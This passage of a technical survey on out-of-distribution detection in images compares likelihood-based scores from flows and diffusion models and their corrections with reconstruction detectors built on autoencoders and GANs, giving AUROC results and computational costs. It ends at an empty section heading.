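Diffusion models can also rank foreign inputs above familiar ones, even though they generate much better images than the flows and VAEs of 2018 and their networks have no coupling layers. This suggests that the failure does not come only from weak models or from the design of flows. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, almost identical to the flow's 0.063. The diffusion model did better than the flow when Fashion-MNIST was the familiar data. It scored 0.240 against MNIST and 0.952 against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, compared with 0.073 and 0.085 for the flow. Likelihood also has a low AUROC in the 2026 comparison by Javid and colleagues.

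Simple images still get higher likelihoods than complex ones at higher resolution. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the log density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of its PNG file. On such data, a computationally intensive likelihood calculation gives a detector little more information than file size does.

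Larger modern networks also have this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a Diffusion Transformer, which many recent image generators use, "can fail catastrophically" as a detector. It also describes a simpler density model whose detection improved steadily as its fit to the familiar data got worse.

Likelihood detects foreign inputs better when the diffusion model learns features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed diffusion likelihoods on the outputs of pre-trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of higher-level features. These likelihoods performed about as well as the best existing detectors. Ding and colleagues conclude that the properties of pixel space cause the problem, not likelihood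 itself.

That agrees with the EfficientNet experiment and with Le Lan and Dinh's point that the choice of description matters. But besides changing coordinates, an encoder discards information, including much of the fine detail that lets a model predict pixels from their neighbours, so the detector can only pick up differences that the encoder has kept.

Estimating density in a latent space instead of on pixels does not always work either. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this approach matches established detectors when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset. But its AUROC is 0.503, close to chance, when the familiar data is 200 ImageNet classes and the foreign data is NINCO, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's classes.

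## Corrections to likelihood scores and what they cost

Most corrections to the likelihood rule keep the trained model and change how the detector uses its output. Some divide the likelihood by a second likelihood, some check whether it is typical of in-distribution images, and some combine several models or refit part of the model to each input. The extra computation per image ranges from almost none to many network passes. More recent work computes the plain likelihood on learned features instead of pixels.

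### Comparing two likelihoods

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. In their autoregressive model of Fashion-MNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and handwritten digits have more black than clothing does. They therefore trained a second model, the background model, on noisy copies of the training images, and took the difference

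$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. A low value marks a foreign input. To make the noisy copies, they replaced a random 10% to 20% of the pixel values with other values, which damages shapes more than it damages overall statistics. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the content that the noise destroyed still counts.

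Over ten training runs, the ratio raised the average AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues also tried it on DNA. They trained their model on 250-base fragments from ten classes of bacteria, and the out-of-distribution fragments came from classes that biologists discovered later. The AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. The DNA test is more realistic because biologists do find new bacteria after a classifier has been built.

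The ratio needs a well-chosen amount of noise, which Ren and colleagues chose with the help of data from other datasets. Its performance also depends on the type of model. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) applied it to Glow with a noise rate of 15% and got an AUROC of 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the same as for the plain likelihood. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) got 0.265 with a VAE. They point out that a VAE compresses each image into a compact code, so it does not model individual pixels closely enough for the background to cancel. The ratio requires a second training run and, for each image, a second network pass that can run alongside the first.

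Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid the second training run by using an ordinary lossless image compressor. Their OOD score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}-L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits, divided by the number of values $d$. This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in $n$ bits in effect gives it a probability of $2^{-n}$.

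A worked example shows how the subtraction reverses a wrong ranking. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension for an average CIFAR-10 test image and 2.389 for an average house number, so the house number looked more familiar. Suppose a compressor stores the photograph in 1,690 bytes and the house number in 1,000. Spread over 3,072 values, that is 4.401 and 2.604 bits per dimension. The OOD scores are then

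$$3.464-4.401=-0.937 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.389-2.604=-0.215.$$

The house number now has the higher OOD score. Glow uses almost one bit per value less than the compressor on the photograph, the kind of image it was trained on, but only a fifth of a bit less on the house number. The margin is thin enough that a compressor that used 1,310 bytes for the house number, and still 1,690 for the photograph, would restore the wrong ranking.

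The identity from the previous section shows why both corrections work. For images from any distribution $Q$, the entropy appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}).$$

Simple images therefore no longer score higher just because they are simple. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to it. But the result depends on how well the reference model fits the out-of-distribution images, which nobody can check in advance.

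Using Glow and the FLIF compressor, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. File size alone gave 0.077, so Glow's likelihood had ranked these images much as their compressed size did. Results vary with the compressor and the datasets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, PNG gave 0.787 and JPEG2000 gave 0.974, but JPEG2000 gave only 0.493, no better than guessing, when the model was trained on Fashion-MNIST and the out-of-distribution images were MNIST digits.

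On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, the correction gave an AUROC of 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. The higher figure overstates how well the method detects OOD images, because Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution images from the training set. Compared with those training images, even held-out CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618, where a sound detector would give 0.5. Some of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the images being new to the model, but in actual use the in-distribution images would be new to it too.

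The compression correction fails badly on random noise when the model is a VAE. Noise is almost incompressible, so the correction subtracts a lot, and a VAE's likelihoods differ too little between datasets to offset this. Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.032 for CIFAR-10 against noise with the correction, although the plain likelihood separates the two perfectly. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the idea to diffusion models, where image complexity mainly distorts the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels. With a flow or an autoregressive model, compressing one small image adds little computation to the single network pass.

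### Checking whether the likelihood is ordinary

The typicality test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues extend the typical-set condition to a batch of $M$ images and reject the batch if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon.$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, and $\epsilon$ is the 99th percentile of the left-hand side over 50 random batches of held-out familiar images. Both are computed before deployment. After that, each image requires one likelihood computation.

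Batches help because an average varies less than a single value, so two overlapping histograms separate as the batch size $M$ grows. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and 100% of batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. But every image in a batch must come from the same source. If one upload in a thousand is foreign, a batch of ten will almost never contain more than one foreign image, and the nine familiar images will dilute its effect on the average. A system that receives inputs slowly would also have to wait for the batch to fill.

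On single images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 for the test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The test does worse than plain likelihood when out-of-distribution images have low likelihoods, as they should. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, for instance, AUROC drops from 0.914 with plain likelihood to 0.848 with the test, because the test also raises the OOD scores of in-distribution images with unusually high likelihoods.

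Larger batches can't help when the two datasets have the same average likelihood. A Glow trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR images nearly identical likelihood histograms, and the CIFAR images as a whole were even closer to $\hat H$ than held-out faces were. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images each. The detection rate also depends on the model. After training on Fashion-MNIST, the test caught 99% of pairs of letter images from NotMNIST with a VAE, but only 1% with PixelCNN.

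Nalisnick and colleagues saw such overlaps as a fundamental limit on using likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues found a way around the CelebA case. The CIFAR images had unusual combinations of latent density and volume term that happened to add up to an ordinary total. Their method, density of states estimation (DoSE), therefore examines several statistics $T_j$ of each image. It estimates how common each value is among the training images and adds up the results:

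$$\text{OOD score}(x)=-\sum_j \log \hat q_j\bigl(T_j(x)\bigr).$$

Each $\hat q_j$ is a smoothed histogram of one statistic. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the latent density and the volume term, which all come from the same pass. For a VAE, Morningstar and colleagues estimate five statistics, including the two terms of its likelihood bound, by averaging over 16 sampled codes. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. A second version replaces the histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which learns one boundary around the familiar values of all the statistics together. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.634 with the typicality test to 0.861 with histograms and 0.949 with the support vector machine.

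### Ensembles and refitting

Choi and colleagues proposed training several models and penalising disagreement among them. Their criterion, WAIC (Watanabe-Akaike information criterion), is

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and variance run over the separately trained models, usually five. Low values mark foreign inputs. The idea is that the models agree where they have seen data and differ elsewhere.

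Serrà and colleagues quote WAIC's original AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN as 1.000, but later groups did not reproduce it. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows and found that the WAIC values of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or exceeded them. Copying the original optimiser and stopping rule made no difference. Morningstar and colleagues, including Alexander Alemi, who co-proposed WAIC, measured an AUROC of 0.143. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST with five autoregressive models.

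The formula suggests why results might vary so much. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats between them on SVHN (about 0.02 bits per dimension) would cancel SVHN's average advantage of about 2,290 nats per image. Small differences in training could therefore decide whether WAIC works. The two terms also have different units, so switching from nats to bits can change the ranking. A five-model WAIC needs five training runs, five models in memory and five passes per image, though the passes can run in parallel.

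Morningstar and colleagues compared most of these corrections on the same trained Glow models, so differences in training can't explain the differences in results. The figures are AUROCs, with the in-distribution dataset listed first. DoSE refers to the version that uses histograms.

| OOD score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
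| Likelihood | 0.064 | 0.990 | 0.404 | 0.520 | 1 |
| Background ratio | 0.064 | 0.819 | 0.323 | 0.520 | 2 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.802 | 0.507 | 0.532 | 5 |
| Typicality, single image | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.634 | 0.548 | 1 |
| DoSE | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.861 | 0.569 | 1 |

The methods that need extra models did worst here, so more computation did not improve detection. None of the five did much better than chance on CIFAR-100. They did no better when the out-of-distribution images were upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, with the highest AUROC in this group at 0.533. The corrections can keep simple images from scoring as in-distribution, but they don't make a pixel model sensitive to what a picture shows.

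Likelihood regret, the method of Xiao and colleagues, works only for VAEs and spends its computation on each input separately. It measures how much better the likelihood bound $\mathcal L$ could be if the distribution of codes $q$ suited this one image:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_q \mathcal L(x;q)-\mathcal L(x;q_{\text{encoder}}).$$

The detector computes the bound, adjusts a copy of the encoder by gradient steps to raise the bound for this image, computes the bound again and subtracts the first value from the second. Because the decoder stays fixed, the exact log-likelihood is the same before and after and cancels, so likelihood regret doesn't depend directly on how high the likelihood is. It measures the encoder's error on this image, which should be small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones.

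The method raised the AUROC from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.201 to 0.988 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. It also detected random noise with an AUROC of 0.994. It was weaker on CelebA faces (0.714) and on LSUN scenes (0.691), whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's. When the decoder was refitted as well, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because a whole network can adapt to any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data.

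Xiao and colleagues report that refitting the encoder takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating a VAE's likelihood from many sampled codes. The gradient steps must run one after another, and each needs a forward and a backward pass. Each image also needs its own copy of the encoder, which makes batching awkward. Refitting only the mean and variance of the code avoids the copies and still gives 0.843 on SVHN.

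### Computing the likelihood of a diffusion model

A diffusion model adds noise at random, but the same sequence of noisy distributions also has a deterministic description, the probability-flow equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,t)-\tfrac12 g(t)^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the forward process shrinks the image and adds noise, and the trained network supplies the score function $\nabla\log p_t(x)$. Call the whole right-hand side the velocity $v(x,t)$. Following it from the input at $t=0$ to pure noise at $t=1$ gives

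$$\log p_0(x(0))=\log p_1(x(1))+\int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

The first term on the right is the Gaussian density of the endpoint. The integral adds up how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart. If they spread a lot on the way to the noise, they must have started close together, so the density at the input was high. The integral is the continuous counterpart of a normalizing flow's volume term.

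Computing the spreading exactly would take one derivative for every value in the image, so detectors use Hutchinson's estimator, which draws a random vector $u$ and computes $u^\top(\partial v/\partial x)u$. The average of this product over random vectors equals the exact answer, and each draw takes roughly one backward pass. The estimate adds some random error to the likelihood.

The network passes must run in sequence because each step starts where the previous one ended. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a solver takes 50 steps with four velocity evaluations each, so one likelihood takes 200 sequential evaluations. Other solvers adjust their step sizes to meet an error limit, so the number of passes varies with the input. The lower bound from denoising errors is easier to speed up because each pass starts from the original image with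 fresh noise, and all the passes can run at once.

### From pixels to learned features

Ding and colleagues apply the probability-flow equation to features. Their encoders produce between 384 and 2,560 features per image, and a small diffusion model learns how these are distributed for the familiar images. The model's network, a stack of 12 simple blocks, trains in about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It then computes likelihoods for 1,500 images per second, not counting the time to run the encoder. The method still needs sequential steps, but each takes so little computation that they no longer make it impractical.

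The experiments used the thousand-class ImageNet as the familiar data and four other collections as foreign data. They compared likelihood with two detectors that also need no labels. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the 50th closest training feature, and Residual measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the encoders.

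| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (trained without labels) | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO (without labels) | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 (without labels) | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT (with labels) | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-50d (with labels) | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |

With ViT features, likelihood also had the lowest FPR95, 22.8% compared with 30.2% for Residual and 39.2% for nearest neighbours. When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class, AUROC rose to 0.964 and FPR95 fell to 17.1%. ViM, the best of the established detectors that used label information, had an AUROC of 0.962 and an FPR95 of 18.1%. Likelihood did worse on features from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d, which Ding and colleagues tentatively attribute to those features having more dimensions.

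*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the same idea with a smaller encoder, a ResNet-18 trained on the familiar classes. On near-OOD images, the diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.873 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours. With CIFAR-100 it had 0.762, compared with 0.811 for the best of six established detectors. With 200 ImageNet classes it had only 0.522, compared with 0.837 for the best of the six and 0.709 for a plain Gaussian fitted to the same features. The Gaussian takes under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, whereas the diffusion model took almost 19 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

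The Tartu researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes. The spreading term may also contribute to the problem, as the volume term did in Glow. When they dropped the spreading term and kept only the Gaussian density of the endpoint, AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.894 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.522 to 0.591 on ImageNet, but fell slightly on CIFAR-100.

### Does the credit belong to likelihood or to the encoder?

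The choice of encoder affects AUROC more than the choice of detector. In Ding and colleagues' results, changing the detector while keeping the encoder moves AUROC by at most 0.065 in the table above, but changing the encoder moves likelihood's AUROC by 0.314. The pattern was the same in a medical test with healthy tissue as the familiar data and tumours as the foreign data. Likelihood's AUROC rose from 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, to 0.894 on features from Uni, which was trained on tissue images. Nearest neighbours improved almost as much, from 0.608 to 0.884.

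The encoders were often trained on far more than the familiar data. The ViT was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more categories than the thousand that count as familiar here, and DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. A detector built on either is therefore not comparable to a Glow model trained only on CIFAR-10.

Some evidence still favours likelihood. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features with different settings, and the models that fitted held-out familiar features better also detected foreign images better. On pixels, a better fit can make detection worse. In the Tartu experiments, the diffusion model clearly beat the Gaussian on both CIFAR datasets, so an accurate density can improve detection when the features are already good.

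The Tartu paper also proves that plain likelihood is the best possible OOD score when foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. The ideal score is the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar one, and an even spread makes the foreign density constant, so the ratio depends only on the familiar density. Plain likelihood is therefore a likelihood ratio with a flat background model. Assuming an even spread is a poor fit for pixels, because real foreign images are mostly smooth pictures and almost never random noise. An encoder can bring the assumption closer to the truth, depending on its features and on which foreign inputs arrive.

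## Reconstruction with autoencoders and GANs

Detectors based on reconstruction error do not need to estimate a probability density. They assume that a model trained only on familiar inputs will reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives an example in which a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits reconstructs a picture of a shoe with a larger error than any digit.

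Reconstruction detectors assume that reconstruction error is low on familiar inputs and high on foreign ones, but training enforces only the first part. Most of their failures come from the lack of a constraint on foreign inputs, and most proposed fixes try to add one.

### Encode, decode, compare

An autoencoder has an encoder $g$ and a decoder $h$, as a VAE does, but its encoder turns an input $x$ of $n$ values into a single code of $d$ values instead of a distribution over codes. Training minimises the average squared error on familiar data, and the same error then serves as the OOD score:

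$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\frac1n\,\|x-h(g(x))\|^2.$$

Scoring an input with an autoencoder takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input also shows where the two differ, which a likelihood does not show directly.

*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) treats a diseased image as a healthy image plus a lesion, $x_a=x_n+\delta$. An ideal autoencoder returns $x_n$ for both images, so the healthy image has no reconstruction error and the diseased one has an error of $\|\delta\|^2$. But a network that copied every input would satisfy the training objective just as well without detecting any lesions.

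A variational autoencoder (VAE) can work as a detector in the same way and with the same amount of computation if it decodes a single code. Its penalty on the codes makes little difference to which images it flags. With codes of 16 values, the VAE and the plain autoencoder differed by at most 0.020 in AUROC on the four medical datasets that Cai and colleagues used. The VAE was better at marking which pixels of a brain scan belonged to a tumour, with an average precision of 0.440 compared with 0.332 for the plain autoencoder.

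### The size of the bottleneck

The size of an autoencoder's bottleneck, called the code, largely determines what the detector can find. Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on healthy images with codes of 1 to 128 values. The table gives AUROCs for some of these sizes on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021).

| Values in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
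|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A large code can encode the lesion along with the healthy anatomy, so the lesion reappears in the reconstruction. If the code is too small to describe healthy anatomy, healthy images get large reconstruction errors too. By this reasoning, the code should carry exactly as much information as healthy images contain.

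Nobody knows that amount in advance. A code of four values works best on both sets of chest X-rays, but on Brain Tumor it gives an AUROC 0.163 lower than a code of 32 values does. Cai and colleagues could see this because they had diseased images to test on. A hospital with only healthy images could measure each autoencoder's reconstruction error on them, but that error keeps falling as the code grows, so it doesn't show which size to choose.

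Some researchers attribute the failures to an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy anything. Cai and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the code has fewer than half as many values as the layers on either side of it. (Because those connections are linear, any code smaller than the layers already rules out perfect copying of every possible vector.) In their chest X-ray experiment, the threshold was 512 values. With larger codes, the errors stopped falling, but diseased images still had larger errors than healthy ones, so a wide autoencoder can still be useful. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) notes that most papers justify the bottleneck by analogy and never test a model without one.

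### Why foreign inputs can come back intact

Ruling out a universal copier does not rule out faithful copies of particular foreign inputs. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, start with an autoencoder that has only linear layers. After ideal training on centred data, it projects each input onto the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most:

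$$\hat x = xV_dV_d^\top.$$

The columns of $V_d$ are those directions. Reconstruction leaves any point on the flat surface they span unchanged, however far it lies from the training data.

Suppose the training points all lie on the diagonal between $(-5,-5)$ and $(5,5)$, and the code is a single number. The point $(1000,1000)$ then has an error of zero. The autoencoder reconstructs $(3,4)$, which is far closer to the training data, as $(3.5,3.5)$, with an error of 0.25.

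Deeper networks can behave similarly. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network acts as a linear map there. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which limits this problem, but Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders with sigmoid units can still give low reconstruction errors in the empty space between two clusters of training data.

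One test of image models used a convolutional autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two values. The code space was then searched for points whose decoded image the autoencoder would reproduce well. One such image resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reproduced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

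The decoder generated these images, so they prove that such blind spots exist but don't show how often real foreign inputs fall into them. The blind spots also depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. Two training runs with the same settings may therefore fail on different inputs, which makes it harder to approve a detector. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained model for such images before relying on it.

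Familiar images can also get large errors. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of thirty medical detectors, describes earlier work that found high errors around sharp boundaries in healthy tissue. These errors can hide a moderately bright lesion even when the model has correctly removed it from the reconstruction. Likelihood favours smooth out-of-distribution images, and reconstruction error probably does too, because these images have few boundaries to get wrong.

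### Latent distances and other remedies

One remedy uses the code as well as the reconstruction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code $z=g(x)$ lies from the average training code $\mu$, relative to the spread $\Sigma$ of the training codes:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

This adds almost no computation and detects the point $(1000,1000)$, whose code is far outside the usual range. But it can miss an input whose code falls between two clusters. A code midway between two equal clusters lies at the average, so its distance is zero, lower than that of nearly every familiar input. A mixture of several Gaussians would handle this example better. Bouman and Heskes still doubt that distances or densities in the code space are reliable, because foreign inputs can have codes close to those of familiar inputs.

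Another remedy is a memory module, which stores codes typical of familiar inputs and builds the decoder's input from them. Cai and colleagues compared MemAE, which uses such a module, with a plain autoencoder of the same code size, 16. The module raised AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on RSNA but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on BraTS2021. A plain autoencoder with the best code size for each dataset beat MemAE on all four datasets, but this comparison favors the plain model because its code size was chosen using the test results.

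The normalized autoencoder treats reconstruction error as an energy that defines a probability distribution, so training has to keep the error high away from the familiar data. Bouman and Heskes cite it as an example of limiting what a model can reconstruct beyond its training data. Other designs add noise to familiar images and train the network to remove it, in the hope that the network will also remove real defects.

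A detector can also reconstruct the features of a pre-trained network instead of pixels. *MedIAnomaly* reports that this tends to work better because anomalies stand out more in feature space. But features lose fine detail, which makes small lesions harder to locate.

### AnoGAN and the search for a code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) seems to avoid the copying problem, because a generator trained on healthy images should be unable to produce a diseased one. However, a GAN has no encoder to supply the latent code for an existing image.

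Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, solved this with a search. Their detector, AnoGAN, was the first to use a GAN for anomaly detection. They trained a generator $G$ and a discriminator on a million small patches from retinal scans of healthy people. For each new patch $x$, AnoGAN works as follows:

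1. Draw a random code $z$ and generate the image $G(z)$.
2. Measure how far $G(z)$ is from $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to $z$ and move $z$ a small step in the direction that reduces it. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
4. Repeat until $z$ has moved 500 times, and use the final distance as the OOD score.

The distance combines two terms:

$$\mathcal L(z)=(1-\lambda)\sum|x-G(z)|+\lambda\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|.$$

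The first is the residual, the pixel difference between the two images. The second compares their features $f$, which come from an intermediate layer of the discriminator. Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

Every step runs through both networks, so one patch takes about a thousand forward passes and a thousand backward ones, all in sequence.

The test set had 8,192 patches, which counted as foreign if they contained any retinal fluid. AnoGAN had an AUROC of 0.89. An adversarial autoencoder, which finds the code in a single encoder pass, reached only 0.73 because it tended to reproduce the diseased patches too. At that point AnoGAN's search looked worth the extra computation. The labels covered only fluid, so other lesions that AnoGAN flagged, such as small bright spots, counted as false alarms. Its true AUROC may therefore have been higher than 0.89.

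### Replacing the search with an encoder

Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, trained an encoder $E$ together with the generator. They used a BiGAN, a design whose discriminator judges pairs of an image and a code. One kind of pair contains a real image and the encoder's code for it, $(x,E(x))$. The other contains a random code and the image generated from it, $(G(z),z)$. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell the two kinds apart, while the encoder and generator learn to make them indistinguishable:

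$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\; \mathbb E_x[\log D(x,E(x))]+\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z),z))].$$

If training succeeds completely, the encoder inverts the generator, and $G(E(x))$ is the reconstruction that AnoGAN would have to search for. The OOD score again combines a pixel difference with a term from the discriminator, but computing it takes only a few forward passes.

GANomaly, by Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, puts the encoder inside the generator. The generator is an autoencoder that turns the image into a code $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat x$. A second encoder turns $\hat x$ into another code $\hat z$. Training reduces three differences on familiar images: between the discriminator's features for the input and the reconstruction, between their pixels, and between the two codes. The pixel difference has a weight of 50 and the others a weight of 1. The OOD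 score uses only the codes:

$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\|z-\hat z\|_1.$$

Comparing the code of an image with the code of its reconstruction can detect a foreign image even when the reconstruction is good. When the digit 2 was the foreign class, GANomaly reproduced 2s without any in its training data, but the codes still differed enough to detect them. This is probably because the two encoders have separate weights and learned to produce matching codes only for familiar images.

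In 2019 the AnoGAN group published f-AnoGAN, which keeps the original two-part design but adds an encoder afterwards. As *AutoQC-Bench* describes it, training first fits a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with a more stable objective, to familiar images. It then trains only the encoder, to minimise

$$\frac1n\|x-G(E(x))\|^2+\frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|f(x)-f(G(E(x)))\|^2.$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of discriminator features and $\kappa$ sets their weight. AnoGAN minimised nearly the same distance separately for every test image, whereas the encoder learns to minimise it once, during training. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of retinal imaging, credits this single-step mapping with making real-time detection feasible.

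Both 2018 papers timed their detectors on MNIST digits, using Titan X graphics cards. The table gives the times in milliseconds.

| Detector | What runs for each input | Akcay and colleagues | Zenati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 500 search steps | 7,120 | 6,657 |
| Encoder trained with the GAN | encoder, generator, discriminator | 8.92 | 8 |
| GANomaly | encoder, decoder, second encoder | 2.79 | not tested |

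An encoder therefore made detection about 800 times faster, and GANomaly was about 2,500 times faster than AnoGAN. Zenati and colleagues averaged their times over 100 batches, so their figures may not be single-image latencies, but the ratio is so large that this hardly matters. On an ordinary processor, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) reports 5 to 30 seconds for the AnoGAN search and less than 2 milliseconds for models with encoders.

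### What happened to accuracy

Detection was generally no worse than with AnoGAN. On network-intrusion records, Zenati and colleagues' detector, which uses a jointly trained encoder, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.937, compared with 0.785 for AnoGAN, when both used the discriminator's confidence in the OOD score. Akcay and colleagues compared these two detectors and GANomaly on X-ray images of baggage. For whole firearms, AUROC was 0.703 with AnoGAN, 0.712 with the jointly trained encoder and 0.882 with GANomaly. For knives, it fell from 0.599 with AnoGAN to 0.587 with the jointly trained encoder and 0.520 with GANomaly, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

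The 2023 paper also tested whether search still helps when gradient descent starts from the encoder's code. The reconstructions often improved a lot, but so did those of anomalous inputs, and closer reconstruction helps detection only if normal inputs benefit more than anomalous ones. Detection did not change significantly and often got slightly worse, while the average time rose from under 2 milliseconds to about half a second.

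The GAN itself may not have contributed much either. DAGMM, an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture fitted to its codes, had the same F1 score of 0.937 on the intrusion data. On Hyper-Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, *MedIAnomaly* reports an AUROC of 0.995 for a carefully implemented plain autoencoder and 0.907 for f-AnoGAN. On a set of retinal scans, the plain autoencoder scored 0.964, against 0.905 for GANomaly and 0.851 for f-AnoGAN.

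The GAN figures in that comparison come from other papers, which used different networks and training settings, so it is not a controlled test. But an earlier paper had reported only 0.830 for an autoencoder on the same retinal scans. Differences in implementation therefore changed the score by more than the gains some papers attributed to adversarial training.

### Why GANs make difficult detectors

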